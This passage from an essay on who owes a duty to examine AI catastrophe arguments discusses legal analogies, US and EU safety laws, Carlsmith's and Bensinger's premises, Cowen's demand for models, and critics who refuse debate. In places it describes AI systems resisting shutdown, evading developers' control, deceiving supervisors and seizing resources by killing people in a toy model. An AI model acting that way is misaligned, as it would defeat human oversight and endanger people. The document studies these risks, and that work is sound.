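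In the trial judgment, *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931) held the tugs' owner partly responsible because radios had become almost universal on coastal tugs. One captain testified that 90% of them had one. On appeal, in *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) found no general custom, because many of the radios belonged to the captains and only one company supplied them to its tugs. He still reached the same result. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but that an industry "may never set its own tests", as Whitney quotes him in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for an economics course.

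Hand found no industry custom either way on radios, though people often describe the case as one in which a court overruled a custom of going without them. His famous remark therefore went further than the case required. A 1974 case fits the remark better. The Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test patients under 40. Glaucoma is very rare at that age, but the test was simple and harmless. A Vermont court has cited that decision alongside Hand's 1932 ruling for the Second Circuit.

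An AI researcher who says "nobody in my field reads that stuff" is in a similar position to those eye doctors. Her claim may be true and may partly excuse her, but it doesn't show that the field's standard is high enough. The comparison is limited because weather forecasts and glaucoma tests had a record of being useful, and no comparable record exists for arguments about AI catastrophe. On the other hand, the captains only had to listen to the forecast, and could still have decided to sail on.

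### What each role owes

Rosa, the hospital porter, has no duty to examine the AI risk argument, and neither do most laypeople. Others can expect her to form beliefs in sensible ways and not to pretend to know more than she does. If she wants an opinion, she can find out what specialists think without judging the argument herself. Millar mentions some easy ways to do this, such as surveys of scientists, statements by scientific organisations, or books by science journalists. On AI, she would find that the specialists disagree, and she could reasonably stop there.

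Journalists have a greater duty than laypeople, who depend on them for this kind of information. A reporter covering the dispute has to describe the argument correctly and say who disputes it, but needn't decide who is right. Even two hours before a deadline, she could read a two-sentence paraphrase to a proponent over the phone and ask whether it is fair. A columnist who calls the argument worthless is judging it, so he should be able to say which premise fails. An editor who publishes a review of a book on AI catastrophe should make sure the reviewer has read it, because the newspaper's readers can expect that.

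The duties of machine learning researchers outside safety are less clear. Field's survey suggests that many of them barely know the arguments, and they have a decent defence. A researcher in image compression needn't follow research on how AI agents might resist shutdown, just as a dermatologist needn't follow research on ulcers. But a dermatologist shouldn't give advice about ulcers on the strength of being a doctor. If a journalist asks Kavita, the professor who has trained neural networks for twenty years, whether AI catastrophe is a fantasy, readers will assume that she has looked into it. She should either look into it before answering or say that she works on neural networks but hasn't studied those arguments.

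A researcher's own work can also create a duty to engage with particular arguments. Lena, who trains AI agents, has to read her colleague's paper about shutdown before she approves a release, whatever she thinks of AI risk arguments in general. Her work doesn't require her to read a book about the distant future of intelligence.

The chief executive of Lena's company has a stronger duty to engage with the arguments than anyone else on this list. His decisions may create the danger, and he has information that outsiders lack. He can also pay people to do the reading, so lack of time is a very poor excuse. He needn't study the technical literature himself, but he should make sure that competent people examine whether the company's systems could cause a catastrophe, and that they can report bad news without damaging their careers. He should understand their answer well enough to say which step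 of the argument fails for his products, or what the company is doing about the risk. Like the shipowner in Clifford's story, he has a financial reason to find reassurance convincing, so some of the examiners should come from outside the company.

If one AI company tests its models for attempts to evade control, its competitors can't easily claim that no reasonable company would do so. Hand reasoned similarly about the tugs, concluding that the owners who had seen the need for radios were right and the others were too slow.

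Legislators vote on far more subjects than they can study. Most can rely on a committee's report, provided that the committee has heard the arguments and the objections. The committee's members have a stronger duty to engage with the arguments, because their colleagues are relying on them. Like the official in the worked example about reading, they also have much more at stake in each hour of reading than a private person does. The duty applies whichever way they intend to vote, since a needless ban could do a lot of harm too.

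A regulator responsible for AI has a further reason to examine the arguments. Ruth, the retired chemist, can suspend judgment for as long as she likes, but a regulator who is still undecided when a dangerous product reaches the market has in effect allowed it. The regulator can admit that the question is open, but she should know what it would take to settle it and what to do in the meantime.

Public intellectuals are harder to fit into Goldberg's theory. Nobody appoints them, and no professional body decides what they should have read. Audiences tend to trust a famous psychologist or physicist on new subjects because of his reputation from other work. They may trust him too much, but he usually knows that they trust him. He owes no one an opinion about AI, so any duty he has to examine the arguments must come mainly from choosing to give one.

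### Whether speaking in public creates a duty

One argument for such a duty comes from the norms of assertion. Many philosophers think that a person should flatly assert something only if they know it. Benton points out that this explains why people reproach a mistaken speaker by saying "But I took it you knew". When a critic announces that AI will not cause a catastrophe, listeners can expect him to know that it won't, an expectation he doesn't create by merely thinking so in private.

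Turri describes rival possibilities in which assertion might have several norms, none, or one that only ranks some assertions as better than others. But even on the strict view, a critic can comply without reading anything by making a weaker claim, such as "I doubt it, but I haven't read the arguments." The norm requires people either to have enough support for what they say or to say less, so it doesn't directly require anyone to investigate. Benton adds that a speaker may fall short of what listeners can expect even when the relevant knowledge isn't available to anyone. Such knowledge may well be unavailable for AI catastrophe, in which case no amount of reading would entitle critics or proponents to say flatly whether it will happen.

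A better argument for a duty to read is that other people rely on what they hear. Suppose 300,000 people read Martin's column, and one in a hundred decides because of it not to spend two hours on a summary of the AI risk argument. He has then prevented 6,000 hours of reading. That helps his readers if the argument is bad, but if it is good, he has kept 3,000 people from learning something important. He can't tell which without examining the argument at least briefly, and ten minutes of his time is very little compared with 6,000 hours of theirs.

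Speaking about AI also weakens the excuse of limited attention. Someone who has never written about AI can say that he has better things to do, but Martin can't say this convincingly after writing five columns on the subject, because he has already decided that it deserves his attention.

This duty requires people to engage with an argument before rejecting it in public, which is a much lower standard than mastering a whole literature. It also applies to people who publicly endorse the argument, so it doesn't favour either side. Some might object that it would keep cautious critics quiet while enthusiasts went on talking, and that objection would be serious if the duty required mastery. Still, it would be bad if a careful person stayed silent for fear of having missed one paper.

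People say many things about AI that aren't serious assertions, and it would be unreasonable to expect a comedian to study the arguments for AI risk before joking about killer robots. Hardly anyone in the audience will decide against reading Bostrom because of the joke. The setting matters more than the number of listeners, so a scientist speaking to twelve members of a parliamentary committee has a heavier duty to engage with the arguments than a comedian speaking to two million people.

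A deeper objection is that silence can also mislead people. Suppose an engineer is responsible for inspecting a bridge every year and has never mentioned the cracks in it. Drivers will assume there are none, because they would expect him to report any. If he never looked, his silence has done as much harm as a false report. In the same way, the public may take the silence of AI executives and regulators as evidence that they have checked for dangers and found nothing serious.

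So publicly rejecting the arguments seems to create a duty to examine them for people who would otherwise have none. Martin could have avoided that duty by writing about football. But the engineer, the executive and the regulator had to examine the arguments whether or not they planned to say anything. If they didn't, denying the risk in public was a second failing.

### When nobody looks

A profession may have a duty to the public to examine an argument even if none of its members has that duty individually. Goldberg gives the example of public bins that need emptying. If no sanitation worker saw them, it is tempting to say that the sanitation department should have known about them, even though no particular worker should have. He leaves open what it means for a group to know something.

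AI research could be in a similar position. Suppose that examining the AI risk argument properly would take 20 people a year, and that the field has 10,000 researchers. If they split the work equally, each would spend about four hours on it, and together they would produce almost nothing useful. It makes more sense for a few to do all the work while the rest study something else. Each of the others can then truthfully say that it isn't her job. But the arrangement fails if everyone assumes that somebody else has done the work, as Krueger did before 2012.

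If nobody examines the question, the people who could have assigned it to someone are most at fault. In the sanitation department, that is the manager who draws up the rounds. AI research has no single manager, but funders decide which projects to pay for, conference organisers decide which subjects get a session, and heads of laboratories decide whom to hire. Any of them could have had the question examined with fairly little effort. Those who made money from the technology would have had less excuse for leaving it to others.

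Ordinary members of the field have smaller duties. They should be willing to support the examination, for example by reviewing papers on it fairly, and they shouldn't ridicule colleagues who volunteer to do it. They also shouldn't tell the public that the field has dealt with the question unless they know it has. A researcher who does all this has probably done her share, even if the examination never takes place.

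Perhaps nobody would be to blame, because a badly organised group can fail even when all its members behave reasonably. Each funder might have had good reason to think that another was paying for the work. The field would still have failed the public, much as Minh failed his client, and the right response would be to give somebody the job rather than insist on finding a culprit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that the field has given the question of AI risk some attention. Researchers outside safety can now rely on such work instead of repeating it, but if they do, they have to report the disagreement it describes and can't claim on the field's behalf that there is nothing to worry about.

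### What the law makes developers assess

Legislators have now turned some of these expectations into law for the largest AI developers. The European Union acted first, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the three American state laws that followed.

| Law | What a developer must assess | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, meaning risks of large-scale harm across the EU | Duties in force since August 2025; the European Commission has had the power to fine companies since August 2026 |
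| EU code of practice | Four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Voluntary; published in July 2025 as one way to comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Whether its frontier models could pose a catastrophic risk, including when the company uses them internally | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk, with regular summaries of the risk from internal use | Signed in its final form in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
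| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in California and New York, with independent audits of compliance | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

New York's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these companies must publish a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and decide whether to release a model. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says that every three months they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a new model for months before the public hears of it.

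None of these laws requires an executive to believe that AI could kill everyone. As Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains, New York defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists ways this could happen, including expert-level help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. An executive who finds extinction absurd still has to consider whether a model could escape the company's control and kill more than 50 people. This is a sensible way to write the duty, because it requires companies to examine several earlier steps of the AI risk argument without relying on the most disputed one.

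The laws leave companies a lot of freedom in how they carry out the assessment. Each developer writes its own framework, so Hand's worry about an industry that sets its own tests applies. Illinois's audits should help show whether a company did what it promised, but they won't help much if it promised little. In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with the regulator to review companies' frameworks, which could put pressure on the companies with the weakest ones.

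Outsiders will still find it hard to tell how seriously a developer has looked into the risks. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but Bot Mutiny notes that New York's public records law doesn't cover those reports. A journalist or rival researcher may therefore have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

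California's law also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that calls such risks from its own models imaginary could violate the law if it had no reasonable basis for saying so, whereas a columnist who calls them imaginary breaks no law, even if he has read little about them.

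## Whether proponents owe critics a short standard statement

Critics can't say which premise of the AI risk argument is wrong until someone has stated the premises. In the spring of 2023, two well-known academics asked proponents for a standard statement of their case, and neither got quite what he wanted.

### Chalmers asks for premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, asked online whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with premises and a conclusion. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) He had already published an argument in this format. Prinz (2012) restates its last step: if machines become more intelligent than people, they will eventually become superintelligent, because each level of intelligence can be expected to lead to a higher one. Chalmers's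 argument ends before any harm occurs, so he was asking for the steps from superintelligence to ruin.

Yudkowsky answered with lists of relevant considerations. Chalmers replied that he could see "no clear central chain of reasoning" in them, according to the online post *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*. The post tries to supply one in 16 numbered steps. Its central claim is that most possible goals are hostile to human values, because an AI pursuing almost any of them would use up resources that people need. Developers give AI systems their goals by gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a network in small steps to improve its results. The post argues that this method is unreliable, as natural selection was when it gave people desires that only roughly track the spread of their genes. It concludes that AI systems will most likely end up with hostile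 goals.

The numbering makes a weak step easy to find. "Most goals are hostile" and "the method is unreliable" don't imply that a hostile goal is likely. An unreliable archer often misses the bullseye, but her arrows still land near the target rather than at random. A critic can say that trained systems will also end up close to what their developers wanted, and a proponent then has to explain why close isn't good enough.

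Bensinger (2023) answered Chalmers more directly in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He didn't think there was a single canonical source, and he said people expect ruin because of many lines of evidence rather than a crisp deduction. He still offered five premises and a conclusion, "just for the sake of organizing discussion".

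### Cowen asks for a model

*Where's the foom?* quotes a more demanding request from the economist Tyler Cowen, for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself.) People suggested three papers, but none was a refereed article with such a model.

Cowen complained about this in May 2023 on EconTalk, an economics podcast. He said that anyone worried about Covid or climate change can look at many models, dislike some of them and test them against data. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that, after about 20 years of discussion of AI catastrophe, "there isn't a single model done". He added that he didn't think any idea should be dismissed. The episode's description, reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen,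 2023), also mentions his view that worried people are too ready to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

One reader built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then much less aligned once they can deceive people faster than people can supervise them. He sent it to Cowen, and they agreed it was cool but not evidence. Another reader thought any mathematical model at this stage would only imply knowledge that nobody has.

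According to *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, most of the AI safety community ignored the challenge. The post presents its own model, based on a standard economic model in which several consumers trade several goods. Consumer i starts with an amount eᵢⱼ of good j, and every consumer always prefers more of every good. Consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others before trading begins and take what they own. If it trades, it gets at most the total supply of each good j, Σᵢ eᵢⱼ. If it kills the others, it gets the total supply of every good. Killing them is therefore never worse for the AI than trading, and it is almost always better.

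The conclusion is almost an assumption, and the post's author concedes that adding the option to kill feels almost like cheating. In the model, an attack always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can fail, and that the AI owns 60 of the 100 units of a single good and would lose them all if it failed. If the AI cares only about the average amount it ends up with, it should attack only when the chance of failure is below 40%. A commenter also pointed out that nobody in the model produces anything. A real AI might do better by keeping people alive and trading with them.

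Although the model doesn't show that the risk is high, it let a stranger name a doubtful assumption in a few lines, which is much of what Cowen wanted models for.

He was still asking in late 2025. In Conversations with Tyler (2025), he says that worried people should go through peer review and develop a literature, and that they "still refuse to do this". He credits peer review in climate science with separating a strong claim, that the planet is warming, from a weaker one, that the costs of warming are rising. He had offered to referee papers on AI risk for free, and nobody had accepted. He suspects that some leading proponents don't want the scrutiny.

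The word "refuse" is too strong. Two economists who wrote about AI extinction have reported that journals rejected their paper seven times without sending it to referees. When a journal did send it out, a referee complained that the probabilities were subjective, which is true of any probability for an event that has never happened. A philosopher has also published, in a refereed journal, a deductively valid argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Still, Cowen is right that the best-known proponents have mostly written blog posts and popular books.

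It is less clear that a good model is possible yet. A commenter under *Where's the foom?* compared AI with the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists at Los Alamos knew what they had to calculate, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. This excuses proponents from giving Cowen a precise figure, but not from giving Chalmers the premises he wants, since a person can list premises without knowing how likely they are.

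### The candidates

By 2026 there were several candidates for the standard statement. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the argument in 2014, but it is long and explores possibilities more than it defends one chain of reasoning.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report in 2021 that comes much closer to Chalmers's request. It has six premises, and Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

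1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
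5. This will grow until people permanently lose control of the world (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy also published reviews of the report, with overall estimates ranging from far below one in a thousand to above three in four. The reviewers didn't reach agreement, but anyone can compare their figures premise by premise to see where they disagree.

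Some proponents dislike this format. One reply to Cowen's challenge in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* recommended Carlsmith's report but doubted that a chain of conditions suits the subject. Yudkowsky calls this worry the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who splits a claim into many stages may give each a modest probability and end up with a tiny product, even if the claim is likely. This is a real danger, but readers can guard against it by checking whether any stage deserves a higher probability. If each of Carlsmith's six premises is given 90%, the product is 53%.

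In 2025 MIRI published "The Problem", a short statement whose main claims are that AI can go well beyond human ability, that very capable systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published the same year, argues for much the same conclusion, but nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is itself a story, and one of its three parts follows a fictional AI called Sable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is backed by far more experts than either of the others.

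| Text | Length | Explicit premises | Outside review | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | About 350 pages | No | Academic publisher | Bostrom |
| Carlsmith (2021) | About 60 pages | Six, with probabilities | Published reviews | Carlsmith |
| Bensinger (2023) | Half a page, with long notes | Five | Online comments | Bensinger alone |
| MIRI, "The Problem" (2025) | Under an hour's reading | A few headed claims | No formal review | MIRI |
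| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | About 250 pages | Not set out as a list | Popular publisher | Two authors |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | About 200 pages, with a summary | No | Many expert reviewers | More than 100 experts |

The most widely endorsed text doesn't argue that catastrophe is likely, and the texts that do each represent the views of one person or one organisation. For a critic with an hour, "The Problem" is probably the best choice, because it is short and backed by an organisation. Carlsmith's report is better for someone who wants to know how much each premise contributes, though its 2021 figures predate ChatGPT.

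### Where critics leave the argument

Bensinger's five premises are the easiest to compare with what critics say. They concern "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI that can reason about the hard sciences roughly as well as people. He calls systems "early" if developers build them within five years of realising they can.

| Premise | Objection | Who raises something like it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By default, systems that understand their situation and don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can. | A capable system needn't pursue any goal at all costs. | Pinker, on the paperclip machine |
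| 2. By default, they won't value human survival for its own sake. | Developers will solve this in the normal course of their work. | Some of Gates's interviewees |
| 3. By default, developers will make early systems powerful enough to kill everyone. | AI will depend on people for mines, factories and power for a long time. | Richards and colleagues |
| 4. If no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first, premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone. | Three strong defaults may add up to less than "very likely". | Bensinger, who anticipates it |
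| 5. It is very likely that no such breakthrough will come first. | There will be plenty of time for one. | The adversarial collaboration's sceptics, by implication |

The fourth objection, which is easy to miss, is that if each of the three defaults has an 80% probability of holding, given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is only 51%. The fifth is that there are four centuries left for a breakthrough, which follows from the sceptics' forecast that AI would not displace humans as the main force shaping the future until about 2450. The sceptics and Pinker both reject the conclusion, but an answer to Pinker would not address the sceptics' reasons.

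The "Doom Train" is a different way of mapping disagreement. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, imagines the argument as a train journey to "doomtown", with objections as the stops where passengers get off. He lists 83 stops in one video. Shapira says his producer took a live audience through eleven main stops in 2026, from "AGI isn't coming soon" to "AI doomerism is bad epistemology", each with several smaller stops under it.

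The list is a good guide to what people say, and Shapira offers it to help them find out where they disagree. As a statement of the argument, though, it could mislead people into thinking that proponents have to win at all 83 stops. Even with an independent 99% chance at each stop, they would do that only 43% of the time. But many stops are versions of one objection, and proponents can concede others. "No consciousness" and "no soul" are both on the list, and the AI risk argument doesn't need machines to have either. Some passengers even accept that AI will kill everyone and think it would be a good thing. Critics therefore can't tell from the list what they have to refute, as they could from a list of premises.

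### The case for a duty

Cowen's most direct argument in Conversations with Tyler that proponents have a duty is that the "burden of proof is on them". In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden because it wants the court to do something drastic to the defendant. Proponents who want governments to ban the most advanced AI are also asking for something drastic, so they should have to justify it in a form that others can check. Someone who only asks a friend to read two pages has much less to prove.

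Cowen can't conclude from this that the risk is small. The burden of proof also falls on companies, because a company whose product might endanger strangers is asking them to accept that risk. A drug company, for example, must show that a pill is safe before selling it, even if no critic has proved that it kills people. The post with the economic model ends by making Cowen's demand of those who think the risk is minimal, asking them to show their own models. That is fair when they are building AI or advising a government not to regulate it.

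A short text also saves readers time. Suppose 5,000 people want to check the argument, and each would need ten hours to piece it together from books and blog posts. If one proponent spends 200 hours writing a statement that takes an hour to read, the readers save 45,000 hours in total. Omar, the accountant, had good reason to read a two-hour summary but not a ten-hour book, so he may examine the argument only if somebody has written the summary.

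Third, a fixed text keeps an argument from shifting under criticism. Without one, a proponent can claim that AI will very likely kill everyone, retreat to the claim that there is some risk when a critic objects, and return to the first claim once the critic has gone, perhaps without noticing. With a dated text, both sides can see which claim is at issue.

People should change their arguments when they learn something. Yudkowsky has said that in his old debates with the economist Robin Hanson he concentrated on AI systems improving themselves, and missed the possibility that they would become much more capable through ordinary scaling. That revision is reasonable, but a critic who spent years on the older version deserves to be told about it. Another reader complained that "STEM-level AGI" was ambiguous, because it wasn't clear whether a system had to match an average person, an exceptional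 one or all of humanity. Bensinger partly answered and said he would add some of his answer to the post. This improved the text, but a critic who quotes the post now needs to say which version they read.

### The case against

Proponents can object that they have several arguments. Suppose there are two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. A critic who refutes the standard statement of the first has reduced the total risk from 9.75% to 5%, but may wrongly think it is now zero. But proponents can explain in a short text that there are two routes. Textbooks summarise the many independent lines of evidence for evolution in a few pages.

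A more serious problem is that shortening an argument removes the replies to objections. Bensinger's second premise takes one line, and a reader who sees only that line will naturally ask why developers can't just train a system to care about people. His answer includes several sub-claims and a long list of further reading. The premise looks arbitrary without that answer, but the statement would no longer be short if he included all of it. The best compromise is probably to state each premise in a sentence, name the strongest objection to it, and cite exactly where the reply appears.

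Critics also want different things. The 16-step argument was written for philosophers and the economic model for economists, and neither would probably satisfy the other audience. The Doom Train suggests that a text written for somebody who doubts that AI can outperform people would bore somebody who accepts that it can but trusts the developers.

Finally, proponents disagree among themselves. Bensinger thinks ruin is very likely, Alexander thinks it is less likely than not, and Carlsmith first put it at 5%. Nobody has the authority to choose an official view. Bensinger published his post without waiting for his colleagues at MIRI to endorse it, and warned readers not to assume they would.

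These objections rule out a duty to produce one statement that every proponent accepts, but not a weaker duty on each person who publicly asks for burdensome action. That person should name a short text, their own or someone else's, and say how far they agree with it. If a critic refutes one of its premises, the proponent should either defend the premise or say what remains of their case without it. Alexander could name Carlsmith's report and add that he would raise some of the probabilities. This would take him an afternoon at most, and his critics would know what to answer.

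### "Read the Sequences"

Newcomers who raise objections on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, have often been told to first "read the Sequences", his essays on rationality, science and AI, written mainly between 2006 and 2009. The edited collection has more than half a million words, so reading it takes over 30 hours, and most of it isn't about AI risk.

The demand is sometimes reasonable. Some of the essays explain ideas that critics often get wrong, such as why an intelligent machine needn't share human motives. A proponent who has answered the same mistake many times can fairly send a link to the right essay. But telling a critic to read all of them is much like the courtier's reply, because it doesn't identify any mistake.

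It can also make the argument impossible to criticise. A commenter under *Where's the foom?* says some version of foom is obviously true to every expert who studies it long enough and learns the background. On that view, an expert who disagrees hasn't studied enough. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments at length and barely changed their views.

A critic who has read "The Problem" and can say which of its claims fails has done what premise 3 of the charge requires. He doesn't also need to read the Sequences or learn how proponents think about everything else.

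### Whether the lack of a standard text excuses a critic

In 2013, a busy historian who couldn't find a clear statement of the argument for AI risk had a good excuse for not examining it. But neither the lack of a clear statement nor the lack of time was a reason to think the argument false.

Cowen might say that the lack of a model is a reason to doubt the argument. If clever people have worked on a claim for 20 years without producing one, perhaps they can't. This would be strong evidence if they had tried hard and failed. But one person who replied to him in a post wrote that he hadn't tried, because he thought the point too obvious to need a model. The journals' rejections suggest another explanation, since researchers have less reason to write papers that editors won't send to referees. So the lack of a model is weak evidence against the argument, and critics can't appeal to it unless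 they know the literature well enough to have noticed it.

Critics who say they would examine the argument if someone wrote it down have a much weaker excuse than they once did. After 2014 they could read Bostrom, though a 350-page book is a lot to ask of someone with a passing interest. After 2021 they could read Carlsmith's six premises, though few people outside the field had heard of them. By mid-2023 Bensinger's premises and the 16-step argument were free online, and since 2025 MIRI has had a short statement on its own website. A critic who still makes this excuse hasn't searched for long.

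Critics still have part of their excuse, because there is no single standard argument, as Barnett and colleagues complained. The lack of one didn't stop Barnett and colleagues from responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but it does limit what proponents can ask of them. They have examined a leading version of the argument, so they don't have to look for a better one. A proponent who thinks they chose badly should say which text they should have read and what it adds.

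## When each side ignores the other

Accusations of blameworthy dismissal usually come from proponents of AI risk arguments, but critics can make them too. Some critics refuse on principle to debate AI catastrophe, and some proponents leave published objections unanswered. Both sides give reasons, and many of those reasons would equally excuse the other side.

### Ridicule as a policy

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are probably the best-known critics who refuse to debate. In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, they call talk of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" and conclude that the whole framing "needs to be discarded altogether". They think it makes AI companies look powerful and hides the harm those companies' products already do. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because facial recognition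 software had matched his driving licence photo to a video of another man stealing.

Bender and Hanna also host a podcast on which they read out documents about AI and mock them. In *AGI*, an April episode (Bender and Hanna 2025), they read "AI 2027", which had encouraged readers to state their disagreements publicly. Hanna answered, "I don't wanna debate you, bro", and Bender said they would ridicule the authors instead.

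One of Bender and Hanna's reasons is the effort that a proper reply takes. Their podcast began when Bender came across an hour-long blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and found the thought of countering all of it exhausting. (Agüera y Arcas later co-wrote an essay sceptical of extinction risk, so not all their targets are proponents.) Another reason is that they would be debating on other people's terms. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) says she rejects a framing that AI's enthusiasts and doomsayers share, and that such people "don't get to set the terms of debate". The third reason is political. Mulvihill's (2026) review of their book's last chapter in *CBR* describes refusal as a collective responsibility and quotes the chapter's advice to make fun of friends who post AI-generated art. The blurb for 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*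 adds that ridicule keeps big technology companies' claims in check.

Bender and Hanna do read what they criticize. In the episode they object that "AI 2027" gives no source for its estimate of future computing power, and that behaving as if one understands something isn't the same as understanding it. But they mocked the forecast instead of discussing it with the other side, so they had no chance to hear the replies. Anyone on the other side could have pointed out that the forecast came with a separate paper on computing power. The second objection may be right about language models, but it doesn't weaken the core AI risk argument, because a system that only behaved as if it understood biology could still help make a weapon.

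In an interview, *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Bender says that science means building on other people's work, which requires "reading it and understanding it and critically engaging with it". She could fairly say that a speculative scenario on a website isn't science and so doesn't need this kind of engagement. But that argument wouldn't apply to Carlsmith's report, which has premises and published reviews.

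People who refuse debates often say that sharing a stage makes a bad claim look respectable. The historian Deborah Lipstadt refused to debate Holocaust deniers for this reason, but she had read them closely enough to write a book about them. The reason is weaker when a claim already has a platform. *The AI Con* itself describes a 2023 forum at which Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked everyone present for their p(doom) and got answers from 0 to 90%. Critics who stay away from such forums can't undo the respectability that the Senate has given the question, and the senators hear fewer objections.

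### What proponents leave unanswered

When proponents neglect critics, they more often do so quietly. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies*, David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find and that one bottleneck can hold back a whole process, so we have little reason to expect AI to improve itself explosively. He objects to an identifiable step in the argument, in the kind of journal that Cowen wants proponents to publish in.

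The way each side ignores the other has had less attention than it deserves. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write that hardly any scholarly work systematically opposes the existential risk view, and name a 2022 paper by two other philosophers as an exception. They rely on a post from Thorstad's blog for his view that AI existential risk is a distraction. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk.

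That is only one example, and proponents have not ignored the objection itself. Chan and colleagues' *r*, the returns to research effort, already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Answering an objection without answering the person who made it is good enough for finding the truth, though the critic may reasonably feel ignored.

The AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", has given its own reason for not answering every point. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to two critics, predicts that self-improving AI will make their calculations "moot" and says that the project's strongest response is "our entire corpus". That is close to telling critics to read the Sequences. But the reply then says that the project owes its readers a more targeted response, and gives one.

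Both sides also explain their opponents' views by motive or background. Bengio suspects that researchers look away from the danger to protect their view of their own work. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, says the book describes the AI of 2020, and calls this unsurprising because they admit they don't use the technology. According to Eye, a design magazine, Bender and Hanna say people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" should be working to cut carbon emissions but are instead rushing to build bigger models.

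Some of these explanations may be right, but a person with a bad motive can still have a sound argument. The writer C. S. Lewis used the word "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that he is wrong.

### How far apart the two fields are

Researchers in AI safety mostly study how to keep capable systems under control, while researchers in AI ethics study harms such as bias and surveillance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how often the two groups work together. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped which of the 4,564 authors with at least two such papers had written together.

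In one study, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If people in two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about half, so there is a real divide.

The divide is probably less sharp than that figure suggests. In the study, a pure safety author has written only safety papers and a pure ethics author only ethics papers. Two such people can't have written a paper together, because it would belong to both fields. Collaborations across the divide must therefore involve people the study classifies as mixed, who have worked in both fields and make up 51% of the 4,564 authors.

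Roytburg and Miller also think the links between the fields are fragile, because 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so the divide between the fields doesn't explain most of this concentration. Co-author chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs, so ethics researchers are, on average, slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

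The study is weak evidence of who reads whom, since people can answer each other for years without writing a paper together. Its safety keywords include "testing", "robustness" and "jailbreaking", so many of its safety researchers may have no view about extinction. But it does show that a researcher in either field can easily have a career without working with anyone from the other.

Each side has a reason for ignoring the other. Some safety researchers think the ethicists' recommendations are too vague to build into a system. This may justify not using the recommendations, but it doesn't justify ignoring the ethicists' objections. Ethicists complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. This is the main principled reason for refusing to discuss extinction at all.

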